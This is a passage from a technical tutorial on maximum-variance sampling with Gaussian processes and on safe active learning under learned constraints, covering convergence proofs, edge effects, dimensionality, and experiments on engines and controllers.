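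The same argument in reverse shows that the points fill the region. The P-greedy error is at most of order n^(−ν/d), and a hole of radius h would cause an error of order h^ν, so h can be at most of order n^(−1/d). Wenzel and colleagues derive the spacing from the fact that σ is 0 at every reading and rises at a limited slope, so the input with the greatest σ must lie some distance from all earlier readings. This gives a separation distance that is also of order n^(−1/d), so the points are evenly spread in the long run.

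The results need several assumptions:

- The kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, and has finite smoothness. The argument about spacing needs ν greater than 1, although a separate proof covers the rough kernel with ν = 0.5.
- The region is closed and bounded, and its boundary has no infinitely sharp spikes. More precisely, a cone of some fixed size must fit inside the region at every point.
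- The region stays fixed, and the readings are exact.

Santin and Haasdonk's proof doesn't cover kernels like the squared-exponential one in the example. They think it plausible that the holes also shrink at a steady rate for these kernels, but they don't know what the rate would be.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Santin and Haasdonk chose up to n = 1,000 points in balls of one to three dimensions. The error fell as predicted for the Gaussian kernel, but for two kernels of finite smoothness it seemed to fall faster than the proven rate by a factor of √n. The later lower bound shows that such a gain cannot persist as n grows. Wenzel and colleagues measured rates close to the proven one in one, three and five dimensions.

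They also showed that the guarantees still hold if each reading is taken at any input whose σ is at least a fixed fraction of the greatest σ. This helps because the exact maximum is hard to find in several dimensions, where σ has a peak in every gap between readings. If a search reliably reaches 80% of the maximum, the error bound grows by a factor of only 1.56.

Santin, Wittwar and Haasdonk (2018), in *Greedy regularized kernel interpolation*, extended the analysis to predictions that smooth the readings instead of passing exactly through them. The Gaussian process smooths the readings in this way when λ² is above 0. The error still shrinks at close to the best possible rate if λ² is small enough relative to the spacing of the points. Their bound covers the error due to the function's shape, but not the error from noise in the readings.

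Noise also changes where the readings go. In the example, σ at an input is still about 0.1 after one reading there. Once σ in the gaps between readings has fallen to that level, the rule starts to repeat earlier inputs, and the separation distance is no longer a good measure of the design's quality.

### The pull towards edges and corners

The model is less certain near the edge of the region than in the interior, even when the gaps between readings are the same size, because an input at the edge can't have readings on every side. After the five readings above, the greatest standard deviation in the gap from 0 to 0.25 is 0.245. The gap from 0.5 to 0.76 is slightly wider, but its greatest standard deviation is only 0.23 because it has two readings on each side. The sixth reading therefore goes in the gap from 0 to 0.25.

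With the linear kernel of the previous section, the model is always least certain at the edge of the disc, so every reading is taken there. This is sensible for linear functions, whose slope is easiest to measure at the extremes, but the readings would not show whether the true function bends in the middle. A smooth kernel with a long lengthscale produces similar but milder behaviour.

Noise can also make the rule keep choosing points at the edge. Navabi and Takoudis (2026), in *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves*, simulated curves that rise to a plateau and found that on average 4.7 of 20 readings went to the upper end of the range. That end has data on only one side, and the curve's height there depends on every parameter in their model, so repeating a reading there reduced the uncertainty less than repeating one in the interior would have.

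As the number of dimensions grows, more of a region's volume lies near its boundary. In a square with sides of length 1 and the same kernel, the first reading is at the centre, the next four are at the corners, and the next four are at or near the midpoints of the sides, so eight of the first nine lie on the boundary. In a cube, the eight corners follow the centre. The share of the volume within 0.1 of the boundary is 20% in one dimension, 67% in five and 89% in ten. A ten-dimensional cube has 1,024 corners, and with a short lengthscale the rule can use all its available readings on the boundary before it returns to the interior.

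Such readings are also less useful for learning the region as a whole. With a lengthscale of 0.2, one reading lowers σ by at least 10% at every input within a distance of 0.26. At a corner, most of that ball lies outside the region:

| Dimensions | Share of the region affected by a reading at the centre | At a corner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 26% |
| 2 | 21% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.0003% | 0.0000003% |

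The rule does not account for this, because it chooses an input only by the uncertainty there, not by how much a reading would reveal about other inputs. The corners eventually need readings if the true function matters as much there as elsewhere, but the early readings are poorly placed if the experimenter cares mainly about typical inputs. When the region is a safe set, readings at the edge can also help to enlarge it, as a later section explains.

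### How many readings a region needs

The last row of the table also shows why no placement rule can cover a large region in many dimensions. In the example, a spacing of 1.25 lengthscales brought the worst-case standard deviation down to 0.245. A grid with that spacing in a cube with sides of length 1 needs the following number of readings:

| Dimensions | Lengthscale 0.2 | Lengthscale 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
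| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 25 | 81 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 59,049 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 3.5 billion |

Halving the lengthscale here multiplies the number of readings by 1.8^d, which is about 19 in five dimensions and about 360 in ten. The number actually needed is higher still, because in more dimensions the centre of a grid cell is farther from the nearest readings, so σ is larger there.

The number of grid levels an input needs depends on its lengthscale, which may differ between inputs. An input with a lengthscale of 0.8 needs only two. A function of ten inputs is therefore learnable if it varies slowly with most of them and the experimenter knows or can estimate which ones. Otherwise, the worst-case uncertainty stays close to its starting value for any realistic number of samples, and the rule gives little reason to prefer one location to another.

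### Compared with a grid

In one dimension a well-chosen grid does as well as maximum-variance sampling, or better. For five readings in the example, the placements compare as follows:

| Placement | Greatest σ |
|---|---|
| Maximum-variance sampling: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.76, 1 | 0.245 |
| Grid including the ends: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.245 |
| Centres of five equal cells: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.38 |
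| Grid moved slightly inwards: 0.04, 0.27, 0.5, 0.73, 0.96 | 0.20 |

The grid of cell centres does worst because it leaves the ends uncovered. The best of the four placements has its outermost points just inside the ends, where a reading reduces uncertainty on both sides. Maximum-variance sampling doesn't produce this placement because it picks one point at a time and the very end is always the most uncertain.

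Maximum-variance sampling is more flexible than a grid. It can stop or continue after any reading, whereas an experimenter who has finished a five-point grid and can take one more reading has no natural place to put it. Maximum-variance sampling also adapts automatically when the lengthscale differs between inputs, and it works on regions of any shape. With a grid on an irregular region, the experimenter has to spend extra effort deciding which points to keep, and the grid may leave strips along the boundary uncovered.

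### Compared with random points

Random points leave larger gaps than deliberately placed ones. If 20 points fall uniformly at random on the interval from 0 to 1, the widest gap is 0.17 on average. If the 20 points are evenly spaced and include both ends, every gap is 0.05.

Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2023), in *Random Exploration in Bayesian Optimization*, proved that random points reduce the worst-case variance at the same order as maximum-variance sampling. With noise, the greatest σ² after n random readings is at most of order λ²γ_n/n, with high probability. Without noise, the greatest σ² shrinks at the P-greedy rate, up to logarithmic factors. The points must be drawn independently from a distribution that gives every part of the region some chance of being sampled, such as the uniform distribution.

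The proof compares the information in the sample with the information in the whole distribution. With enough random points, the sample represents all the important patterns of variation that the kernel allows, and the patterns it misses contribute little variance. This is why the theorem's main condition is that n must exceed a threshold. The threshold depends on the kernel, the noise variance and the chosen distribution. Salgia and colleagues estimate it by assuming that the eigenfunctions are bounded, which nobody has verified for the common kernels. The theorem may give no guarantee for a budget of 20 readings.

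Random sampling has two practical advantages. It avoids the search for the point with the greatest σ, a search that becomes slow as the number of inputs grows. Salgia and colleagues used random sampling in an optimisation algorithm that ran about 100 times faster than BPE, an earlier algorithm with an equally good guarantee. Their result for random sampling also holds on any closed and bounded region, whereas the sharpest results for maximum-variance sampling require a well-behaved boundary. This helps when an algorithm keeps discarding parts of the region, because what remains can have an irregular shape.

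So the proven rates give no reason to prefer maximum-variance sampling to random points when readings are plentiful. Maximum-variance sampling could still have a smaller error by a constant factor, or do better when readings are few, but evidence for either has to come from experiments.

### A test on saturation curves

The study by Navabi and Takoudis is such an experiment. They used five families of artificial curves that start at zero, rise and level off, like the coverage of a surface by an adsorbed gas. Input times ran from 0.01 to 5 seconds, and the noise had a standard deviation of a tenth of the plateau height. Every run began with five readings, one at each end and three between them, and maximum-variance sampling then chose 15 more. The model was a Bayesian spline that can only rise, not a Gaussian process, so its uncertainty depended on the readings' values as well as their locations.

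They compared the result with three designs that had the same number of readings, and repeated each comparison 50 times for each family. The position of the rise varied at random, so that no fixed design could profit from knowing it. The average error of each alternative, divided by the error of maximum-variance sampling, was:

- 1.13 for a grid with logarithmic spacing
- 1.19 for random points with logarithmic spacing
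- 1.79 for uniformly random points

Most of the gain over uniform random points comes from the logarithmic scale, because these curves rise mostly at short times and any design that concentrates readings there gets most of the benefit. Maximum-variance sampling did better than the logarithmic grid on three families and equally well on two. Navabi and Takoudis know of no mechanism to explain this small advantage. They point out that the model's uncertainty was a poor guide to where its prediction was wrong, because much of the error came from smoothing, which bends the fitted curve the same way in every run.

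The rule was more reliable than its average suggests. With 20 readings, its error was below the noise level in every run. The two random designs achieved this in only 68% to 94% of runs on the two families with the sharpest features.

The advantage also depended on the model. With Gaussian processes, maximum-variance sampling did no better than the logarithmic grid. The estimated lengthscales were so long that σ was nearly the same everywhere, and the rule kept cycling among a few inputs. All the data were simulated, and each curve had only one input variable, so the study provides little evidence about laboratory data or about several dimensions.

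### Average error and weighted error

Many experimenters care more about the average error than the worst. Seo and colleagues compared maximum variance with a rule that takes the next reading where it would most reduce the average variance over the region. In the example, the average variance after the first reading at 0.5 is 0.65. A second reading at either end lowers it only to 0.48, because half of its influence falls outside the interval. The average-variance rule chooses 0.17, which lowers it to 0.39.

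The average-variance rule takes its third reading at about 0.83. The largest standard deviation is then 0.71, compared with 0.78 after three readings chosen by maximum-variance sampling. So when readings are few, the average-variance rule can do better even at reducing worst-case uncertainty. It needs more computation because it averages the variance over the whole region for each candidate location.

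Sometimes accuracy matters much more in one part of the region than in another. Qing, Moss and Sachs (2026), in *Active Learning for Gaussian Process Regression Under Self-Induced Boltzmann Weights*, study the case in which the unknown function itself determines how heavily to weight errors at each point. For example, the function might give a molecule's energy for each arrangement of its atoms. A molecule spends nearly all its time in low-energy arrangements, so a chemist needs accurate energies there and can tolerate large errors elsewhere. But the chemist doesn't know which arrangements have low energy before learning the function.

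The method uses the current model to estimate the weights, then takes the reading that would most reduce the weighted average variance. To keep exploring, it considers only inputs whose variance is at least the weighted average variance. On standard test functions with one to six inputs, each repeated 30 times, it had a consistently lower weighted error than the alternatives. Maximum-variance sampling sometimes did worse than random sampling because it took readings at uncertain inputs with almost no weight. The ordinary average-variance rule was competitive, but it also took readings at unimportant inputs.

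The choice of goal mattered when Qing and colleagues predicted a score for how promising each of about 20,000 molecules would be as a drug. Over the whole collection, all the methods were about equally accurate. Among the highest-scoring molecules, the methods that ignored the weights, including maximum-variance sampling, were less accurate than predicting that group's average score for every molecule. The weighted method was about as accurate as predicting the average.

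## How does the method work when the safe set must be learned from the same data?

When the safe set is unknown at the start, each reading improves the model of the function and gives evidence about which other inputs are safe to measure. The safe set changes as the data come in, so the experimenter can't plan the readings in advance, and part of the proof for a fixed safe set no longer holds.

### The loop

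Safe active learning starts with a few readings in the safe seed and then repeats four steps:

1. Fit one model to the quantity to be learned, f, and another to the constraint, s.
2. Use the model of s to compute the safe set S_t.
3. Measure f and s at the input in S_t where the model of f is most uncertain.
4. Add the new values to the data.

The experimenter stops when the budget runs out or when the largest σ_t(x) in S_t is small enough. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) applies a similar limit to a controller that learns while it works. A soft constraint pushes the controller to visit uncertain operating regions, up to a preset threshold, while it carries out its normal task. The confidence bounds on its output must stay within the safety limits.

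The engine example shows how the safe set changes. Suppose engine speed is the only input and s is the margin between the pressure and its limit. One model, with a lengthscale of 500 rpm, serves for both the pressure and the margin. The prior for s has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 MPa, the noise has standard deviation 0.1 MPa, and the multiplier β is 2. The seed is a reading at 2,000 rpm.

| Reading | Measured margin | Certified speeds afterwards | Greatest σ among them |
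|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at 2,000 rpm | 1.0 MPa | 1,770 to 2,230 rpm | 0.45, at both ends |
| 2, at 2,230 rpm | 1.5 MPa | 1,800 to 2,700 rpm | 0.64, at 2,700 rpm |

The two ends of the first range are equally uncertain, and the engineers choose the upper one. The model predicted a margin of 0.89 MPa there, but the reading is 1.5 MPa, which suggests that the margin increases with speed. The certified range therefore extends a long way upwards. The same slope suggests smaller margins at low speeds, so speeds between 1,770 and 1,800 rpm are no longer certified. Methods that keep all earlier safe sets avoid this loss. The engineers take the third reading at 2,700 rpm.

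If the second reading had been 0.5 MPa, the certified range would have run from 1,600 to 2,330 rpm, and the engineers would have taken the third reading at the opposite end, at 1,600 rpm. The measured values therefore affect where the engineers may measure next, even though the standard deviations still depend only on where they have already measured.

### Points, paths and several outputs

Published versions of the loop differ mainly in how they test for safety. Schreiter and colleagues use a Gaussian process classifier, a model that estimates the probability that an input is safe. A classifier can learn from yes-or-no labels, such as whether an engine shut down, whereas a regression model of s needs a sensor that measures how close the system came to the limit. Among the inputs that pass the test, Schreiter and colleagues measure the one whose prediction has the greatest entropy, which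 for a Gaussian prediction is again the most uncertain input.

Schreiter and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of failure. They test the method on an inverted pendulum by exploring the settings of a controller that must hold it upright.

Their method treats every measurement as a separate point. This is unrealistic for many machines, because the response depends on what the machine was doing a moment earlier, and the inputs can't jump from one setting to another. In *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (2024), a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong therefore plan whole sections of an input trajectory. The model takes the current settings and several previous ones as input. Each section is a ramp that begins where the last one ended, so the experimenter only has to choose its end point. The model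 evaluates the ramp at m points, with m = 5 in the experiments.

The m values along a ramp have a covariance matrix instead of a single variance, and Zimmer and colleagues choose the ramp whose matrix has the largest determinant. The determinant measures the volume of the region in which the values probably lie. It is large if the values are uncertain and the model can't predict how they differ from one another. For two points with variance 1, the determinant is 1 if they are uncorrelated but only 0.02 if their correlation is 0.99, because a reading at one would then almost determine the value at the other. The rule therefore avoids ramps whose points would all provide the same information.

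The safety test applies to the ramp as a whole. The probability that s stays at or above its threshold at all m points together must exceed 1 − α. To choose α, the experimenter fixes the number of ramps, N, and an acceptable probability δ that any of them is unsafe, and then sets

α = δ/N

The probability that at least one of N events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. Here each event has probability at most δ/N, so the sum is at most δ. With 250 ramps and δ = 5%, each ramp may have a 0.02% probability of being unsafe. For a single input, this limit corresponds to a multiplier of 3.54, compared with 1.64 for a limit of 5%, so dividing the limit by 250 only about doubles the multiplier.

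This guarantee assumes that the initial data are sufficient and that the model's uncertainty about s is correct at every confidence level. A later section discusses what happens when the kernel is wrong. The probability that a whole ramp is safe has no simple formula, so Zimmer and colleagues estimate it by drawing random functions from the model. If the allowed probability of an unsafe ramp is 0.02%, 10,000 draws for a borderline ramp contain only two unsafe ones on average, so a reliable estimate takes many draws. Tebbe and colleagues derive a provable bound that needs far fewer.

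*Safe Active Learning for Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (Li, Rakitsch and Zimmer, 2022) extends the method to several quantities that vary together, such as the concentrations of different substances in an engine's exhaust. Each output is a weighted sum of shared hidden functions, each with its own Gaussian process, so a hydrocarbon reading can also reduce the uncertainty about oxygen. The outputs may need different instruments at different costs, so the experimenter measures one output at a time. At each step the algorithm chooses the combination of input and output with the greatest variance.

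Li and colleagues use a separate model for the safety variable and require the probability of safety at each input to exceed 1 − δ. They don't divide δ among the readings, so their test limits the risk of each reading but not of the whole experiment.

### What the experiments found

Zimmer and colleagues compared their method with random selection, which draws ramps at random and takes the first one that passes the same safety test, so the comparison isolates the effect of choosing the most uncertain ramp. They measured the model's root mean squared error (RMSE) and the share of points in randomly drawn trajectories that the model correctly classed as safe or unsafe. They classed the points using only the model's mean prediction, so this share measures how well the model locates the safety boundary, not how large the certified set is.

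The first comparison used an artificial system with two adjustable quantities. The model took the current and previous values of each, which gave four inputs. After ten safe ramps, maximum-variance selection reduced the RMSE faster than random selection and located the boundary sooner. Its results also varied less between the five repetitions. Without the safety test, an average of more than 40% of the ramps were unsafe.

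Zimmer and colleagues also compared their rule, without safety constraints, with an older method that selects ramps by Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the model's output is to its parameters. They adapted the older method to Gaussian processes by measuring the slope of the mean prediction. Their own rule reduced the error more, which they attribute to its direct use of predictive uncertainty.

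The second comparison with random selection used a high-pressure fuel system, with four successive engine speeds and three pump settings as inputs. The method started with 25 ramps around a safe point that an expert had chosen, then planned 250 more. Maximum-variance selection again had lower error than random selection and located the boundary better.

On the fuel system, the safety limit was much looser than the theorem requires. Zimmer and colleagues set α, the permitted probability that a ramp is unsafe, to at least 0.5, so a ramp with little more than an even chance of being safe could pass the test. Over 250 ramps, these permitted probabilities add up to at least 125, so they give no useful limit on the probability that at least one ramp is unsafe. This was tolerable because the system interrupts a ramp when the pressure exceeds 18 MPa. The model of the safety variable also had a prior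 mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, so an input far from all data has only a 2.3% probability of being safe and fails even this loose test. With a prior mean of 0, the probability would be 50%.

Li and colleagues compared three ways of choosing readings under a safety constraint. The first chooses the most uncertain reading using one model shared across the outputs, the second uses the same model but chooses at random, and the third chooses the most uncertain reading using a separate model for each output. They counted how many readings, including the starting data, each method needed to reach a given RMSE, and averaged the counts over repeated runs.

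| Data | Target RMSE | Most uncertain, shared model | Random, shared model | Most uncertain, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated curves, 1 input, 2 outputs | 0.4 | 24 | 42 | 38 |
| Simulated surfaces, 2 inputs, 4 outputs | 0.6 | 83 | 101 | 115 |
| Petrol engine, hydrocarbons and oxygen | 1.0 | 54 | several hundred | 63 |

The starting data make up much of these totals. On the engine data, the shared model reached the target in the 7th round and the separate models in the 16th. On the simulated surfaces, random selection with the shared model beat uncertainty-based selection with separate models, so sharing information between outputs helped more than choosing inputs by uncertainty. On the engine data, uncertainty-based selection with separate models did better than random selection with the shared model.

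They also recorded how many of the chosen inputs were actually safe:

| Data | Most uncertain, shared model | Random, shared model | Most uncertain, separate models | Most uncertain, no safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated curves | 96.2% | 99.1% | 96.8% | 26.8% |
| Simulated surfaces | 98.8% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 78.3% |
| Petrol engine | 99.2% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 85.6% |

The safety test prevents most violations. On both simulated data sets, however, maximum-variance selection made more unsafe choices than random selection under the same test, probably because it favours the edge of the safe set, where inputs barely pass. This did not happen with the engine data, where about 80% of the data were safe to begin with and the temperature was easier to predict than the emissions.

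These experiments measured an average error, and Li and colleagues calculated it only on safe data. The results show that the loop learns a good model of the safe region with fewer readings, but the experiments didn't test how quickly the worst-case uncertainty falls.

### What remains of the proof

The first three steps of the proof for a fixed region hold for any sequence of inputs, so they also hold when the safe set changes. The bound on the sum of the variances at the chosen inputs applies if γ_T is calculated for a fixed region that contains every safe set. The average of these variances, each taken just before its reading, therefore tends to zero whenever γ_T/T does. Zimmer and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the determinants of ramps. Li and colleagues extend it to several outputs, replacing γ_T with the sum of the outputs' information gains.

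The fourth step relied on the chosen input x_t being at least as uncertain as any other input x. But if x was outside the safe set when x_t was chosen, the rule could not have chosen it, however uncertain it was. In the example, σ was 0.93 at 2,700 rpm just before the second reading, about twice the 0.45 at the speed the rule chose. The worst-case uncertainty over the original range then fell from 0.45 to 0.31, but over the set that had grown to include 2,700 rpm it was 0.64.

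The comparison still works for the steps at which x was available. Let n_T(x) be the number of readings, out of T, that the experimenter chose while x was in the safe set. The variance at x is now at most the variance at each of those chosen inputs, and together they can't exceed the limit on the full sum. This gives

σ²_T(x) ≤ 2γ_T / (n_T(x) log(1 + 1/λ²))

In the earlier linear example, where γ_100 is at most 8.52 and λ² is 0.01, this limits the standard deviation after 100 readings to 0.19 for an input that was available throughout. The limit rises to 0.61 for an input that joined ten readings before the end, and for one that joined a single reading before the end it exceeds 1, the largest σ could be with no data.

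While the safe set stays the same, the original argument applies to every input in the set. After n readings in such a stretch, the worst-case variance is within the bound for n readings on a fixed region. Readings taken before the stretch can only help, since information has diminishing returns and n further readings can't add more than γ_n.

Whether such a stretch occurs depends on how often the set grows. Suppose there are M candidate inputs and the set never loses any of them. Then at most M − 1 readings can enlarge it, so a long enough experiment must contain a long stretch without growth. With 1,000 candidates, this argument guarantees a stretch of 100 readings without growth only after about 100,000 readings. Real experiments usually need far fewer because many inputs join at once, as the speeds from 2,230 to 2,700 rpm did in the example. Maximum-variance sampling does nothing to make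 the set stop growing sooner. A later section covers methods that choose readings to enlarge the set.

Zimmer and colleagues corrected their theorem because of a similar problem. The original version compared the chosen ramps with arbitrary ramps. But every ramp must start where the previous one ended, so most of those alternatives weren't available when the choice was made. The corrected version compares each chosen ramp only with ramps that share its starting point.

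For changing safe sets, Li and colleagues explicitly require each comparison input to lie in the safe set of its own step. Their result therefore doesn't cover an input that never enters the safe set. That input can keep nearly all of its initial uncertainty, however many readings the experimenter takes elsewhere.

The result for ramps is also limited because an average determinant close to zero doesn't imply that the predictions along the ramps are accurate. The pair of points with a correlation of 0.99 had a determinant of only 0.02, although the standard deviation at each point was still 1.

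All these results assume a fixed kernel, but both groups re-estimated the kernel's parameters during at least some of their experiments. The results also apply only to the model whose uncertainty determines the choice of input. If the experimenter chooses inputs by the uncertainty of f, the sum of variances for s is still bounded, because that bound holds for any inputs. But the fourth step fails for s even on a fixed set, because s may still be very uncertain at an input where f is well known.

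### Confidence intervals when the choice depends on the noise

The growing set weakens the bound on σ. Learning the set from the data also complicates the link between σ and the actual error, because S_t depends on noisy readings and the noise therefore influences where the experimenter measures next. If noise had raised the second reading in the example from 1.5 to 1.6 MPa, the certified range would have ended at about 2,730 rpm instead of 2,700, and the location of the third reading would have shifted too.

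The error that noise causes in a prediction is a weighted sum of the errors in the individual readings. In a planned design, the weights are fixed before the noise occurs, so the errors are independent of the weights and partly cancel. This is why confidence intervals for planned designs can be so narrow.

When the safe set is learned from the same data, an error in one reading affects where later readings are taken, and therefore the weights. For example, if the measured margin at an input near the safety boundary is too low, the input may drop out of the safe set, and then the experimenter can't correct the error with another reading there. If the measured margin is too high, the input stays in the set and the experimenter can measure it again. Because of this difference, the noise no longer averages out in the same way.

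For a planned design and one fixed input, the multiplier that Vakili and colleagues derived was

β = B + (R/λ) √(2 log(1/δ))

They compare this with an interval that Chowdhury and Gopalan published in 2017, which allows each location to depend on the noise in earlier readings. For a noise variance of λ², its multiplier is

β_t = B + (R/λ) √(2(γ_t + 1 + log(1/δ)))

Neither result implies the other. The second multiplier contains γ_t, but its interval covers all inputs together, which a safe set requires. The first one covers many inputs only if the experimenter divides δ among them. For B = 2, R = λ and 95% confidence, the multipliers are:

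| γ_t | Planned, one input | Planned, 1,000 inputs | Dependent on the noise, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 16.4 |

The newer interval quoted in the section on worst-case uncertainty has multipliers lower by nearly 2 than those in the last column. The dependence therefore widens the interval only slightly when γ_t is small, but a lot when the kernel is rough or there are many inputs.

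A larger multiplier shrinks the safe set. With a multiplier of 2, the first reading in the example certified every speed within 230 rpm of the seed. With 4.7, the same reading would certify only speeds within 92 rpm, and with 7.0 only those within 50 rpm. At 16.4 even the seed would fail the test, because one noisy reading of 1.0 MPa leaves a standard deviation of 0.10 there. The experimenter would then have to rely on prior knowledge that the seed is safe and repeat the reading before moving outwards.

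The factor can also determine whether the error bound tends to zero. On a fixed region, the worst-case σ falls like √(γ_T/T). With a planned design, the multiplier adds only logarithmic factors, so the bound still tends to zero if γ_T is small enough compared with T. A multiplier that grows like √γ_T changes the bound to γ_T/√T, which, as Vakili and colleagues point out, tends to zero only if γ_T grows more slowly than √T. For a Matérn kernel, γ_T grows like T^(d/(2ν + d)), so this requires d < 2ν. With ν = 2.5, that allows up to four inputs. With five or more, the bound doesn't shrink to zero even if the safe set stops growing, though the actual error may.

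One way to avoid the wider intervals is to assume that the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. The model's probabilities then remain correct for any choice based on past data, because the posterior distribution already accounts for those data. Zimmer and colleagues rely on this kind of assumption, so their safety test needs no γ_t. But the prior must then be correct, which is a stronger requirement than a limit on the function's norm.

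Another way is to work in batches. The experimenter computes the safe set, plans a batch of readings inside it, and updates the set only after taking them all. The locations then depend on the noise in earlier batches but not on the noise in the current one, so the planned intervals are valid if the experimenter calculates them from the current batch alone. The region is also fixed during the batch, so the fourth step of the proof holds again. The experimenter must fix the batch in advance rather than look back for a stretch in which the set happened not to change, because the noise influences when such stretches occur. With batches, the intervals can't use earlier readings, and the safe set can't grow until the batch is finished.

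## When does the estimated safe set contain unsafe points?

An input enters the safe set when the lower bound on s reaches the threshold, and this lower bound comes from the model. If the model is wrong, an unsafe input can pass the test comfortably. A certificate of safety is therefore conditional: the input is safe with high probability provided that the model's assumptions are true. The usual assumptions are:

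- The kernel and its lengthscale correctly describe how fast s can change.
- The RKHS norm of s is at most B, or s is a random draw from the Gaussian process.
- The noise is no larger than the model's noise variance implies, and independent from one reading to the next.
- In SafeOpt and some related methods, s has a known Lipschitz constant L.
- The inputs in the safe seed really are safe.
- The function s stays the same throughout the experiment.

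An unsafe seed setting and an underestimated noise level can hide each other. Suppose an expert's seed setting exceeds the pressure limit by 0.2 MPa. The sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 MPa, but the model uses 0.1 MPa, and the first reading happens to show a margin of 0.3 MPa. With the engine model of the previous section and a multiplier of 2, the lower bound on the margin is 0.10 MPa, so the reading seems to confirm the expert's judgement. With the correct noise variance, the lower bound would be −0.65 MPa.

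### A dip between two safe readings

If the lengthscale is too long, the estimated safe set can include an unsafe region where no readings have been taken. Suppose the engine has a narrow resonance at 2,250 rpm. The true margin is 1.5 MPa at most speeds, but it is negative between about 2,212 and 2,288 rpm, and is −0.5 MPa at 2,250 rpm. The engineers have readings of 1.5 MPa at 2,000 and 2,500 rpm. They use the same model as before, with a lengthscale of 500 rpm, although 100 rpm would describe this engine better.

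| Model's view of 2,250 rpm | Lengthscale 500 rpm | Lengthscale 100 rpm |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted margin | 1.64 MPa | 0.13 MPa |
| Standard deviation | 0.19 MPa | 1.00 MPa |
| Lower bound with β = 2 | 1.26 MPa | −1.87 MPa |

With the long lengthscale, the whole dip is inside the estimated safe set. Raising the multiplier helps little, because the lower bound at 2,250 rpm stays positive for every multiplier up to 8.5. Maximum-variance sampling won't take a reading in the dip soon either, because σ is largest at the ends of the certified range, about 1,690 and 2,810 rpm, where it is 0.50 MPa.

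A correct norm bound would have prevented the error. Under the long-lengthscale kernel, any function passing through 1.5, −0.5 and 1.5 MPa at the three speeds has a norm of at least 12.4. An engineer who knew this would use a multiplier above 12, and 2,250 rpm would fail the test. But a function of norm 1.7 fits the two actual readings exactly, so the data give the engineer no reason to choose such a large B.

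Re-estimating the lengthscale from these readings would make the problem worse. Two equal readings are more probable the more strongly the model correlates them, so their likelihood keeps rising as the lengthscale grows. Shortening the estimate would require readings from the dip, where the engineers have not measured.

Suppose they eventually measure at 2,250 rpm and find −0.5 MPa. This is 9.9 standard deviations from the model's prediction, whereas with a lengthscale of 100 rpm it would be only 0.6. Yet σ at 2,250 rpm falls from 0.19 to 0.09 MPa, because with fixed settings it doesn't depend on the measured values. The model now excludes the dip, but its predictions elsewhere become more optimistic. A very smooth curve that falls and rises again within 500 rpm must keep rising steeply beyond 2,500 rpm, so the prediction at 3,000 rpm jumps from 0.7 to 4.4 MPa. A reading that broke the limit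 has therefore moved the upper end of the certified range from about 2,810 to 3,475 rpm.

Engineers would find the problem by checking the size of the prediction errors, but only after the violation. To avoid the violation, they need to know beforehand how narrow a dip could be.

### The multipliers that practitioners use

The theory requires a multiplier, β, that depends on B and on the information in the data, but in practice people usually pick a constant. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a review of 110 studies that tuned controllers on real hardware, credits Berkenkamp and colleagues with bringing safe Bayesian optimisation to the field in 2016. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that the 2016 work set β to 2 and that later robotics papers set it to 3 or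 4. They know of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a theoretically valid multiplier.

Fiedler and colleagues tested whether this matters on 100 random functions on [0, 1], each with an RKHS norm of 10 under a squared-exponential kernel. They drew 10,000 data sets for each function and checked whether the interval with β = 2 contained the whole function. On average, the interval failed to do so for 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, so the failure rate must have been near zero for many functions and very high for others.

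They then ran SafeOpt itself, again 10,000 times on each function. They compared the constant β = 2 with a valid multiplier, computed for each of three values of B with a permitted failure probability of 1%, and with their own alternative, LoSBO, described below.

| Method | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | The same, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
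| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

The constant multiplier is unsafe in about one run in 25 on average across functions, but in more than one in four for the worst function. Someone tuning a single machine has only one function and doesn't know whether it is a bad one. The correct B produced no violation in a million runs, far below the permitted 1%, so the valid intervals are wider than these functions need. These wide intervals also kept nearly a third of the runs from starting. Doubling B raised this share to two thirds, so assuming a very large norm is not a solution.

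Fiedler and colleagues consider the norm bound B the weakest point of the theory. They know of no way to derive a numerical value for it from realistic engineering knowledge, except in trivial cases. The user also cannot try several values and keep the one that works, because the trials themselves would have to be safe.

In a further test, they gave the algorithm a lengthscale four times too long. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. An average can't exceed the worst case, so one of these figures must be wrong, but both are far above 1%. With the correct lengthscale, using a squared-exponential kernel for functions from a rougher Matérn kernel hardly changed optimisation performance. They suspect that the lengthscale matters more than the type of kernel.

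### Relying only on a Lipschitz constant

LoSBO stands for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation. It still uses a Gaussian process to choose the next input, but not to decide what is safe. If the noise never exceeds E, a reading y at x′ implies that s(x′) is at least y − E. If s has the Lipschitz constant L, its value at any other input x is lower by at most L times the distance. The reading therefore certifies every x with

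y − E − L·‖x − x′‖ ≥ h

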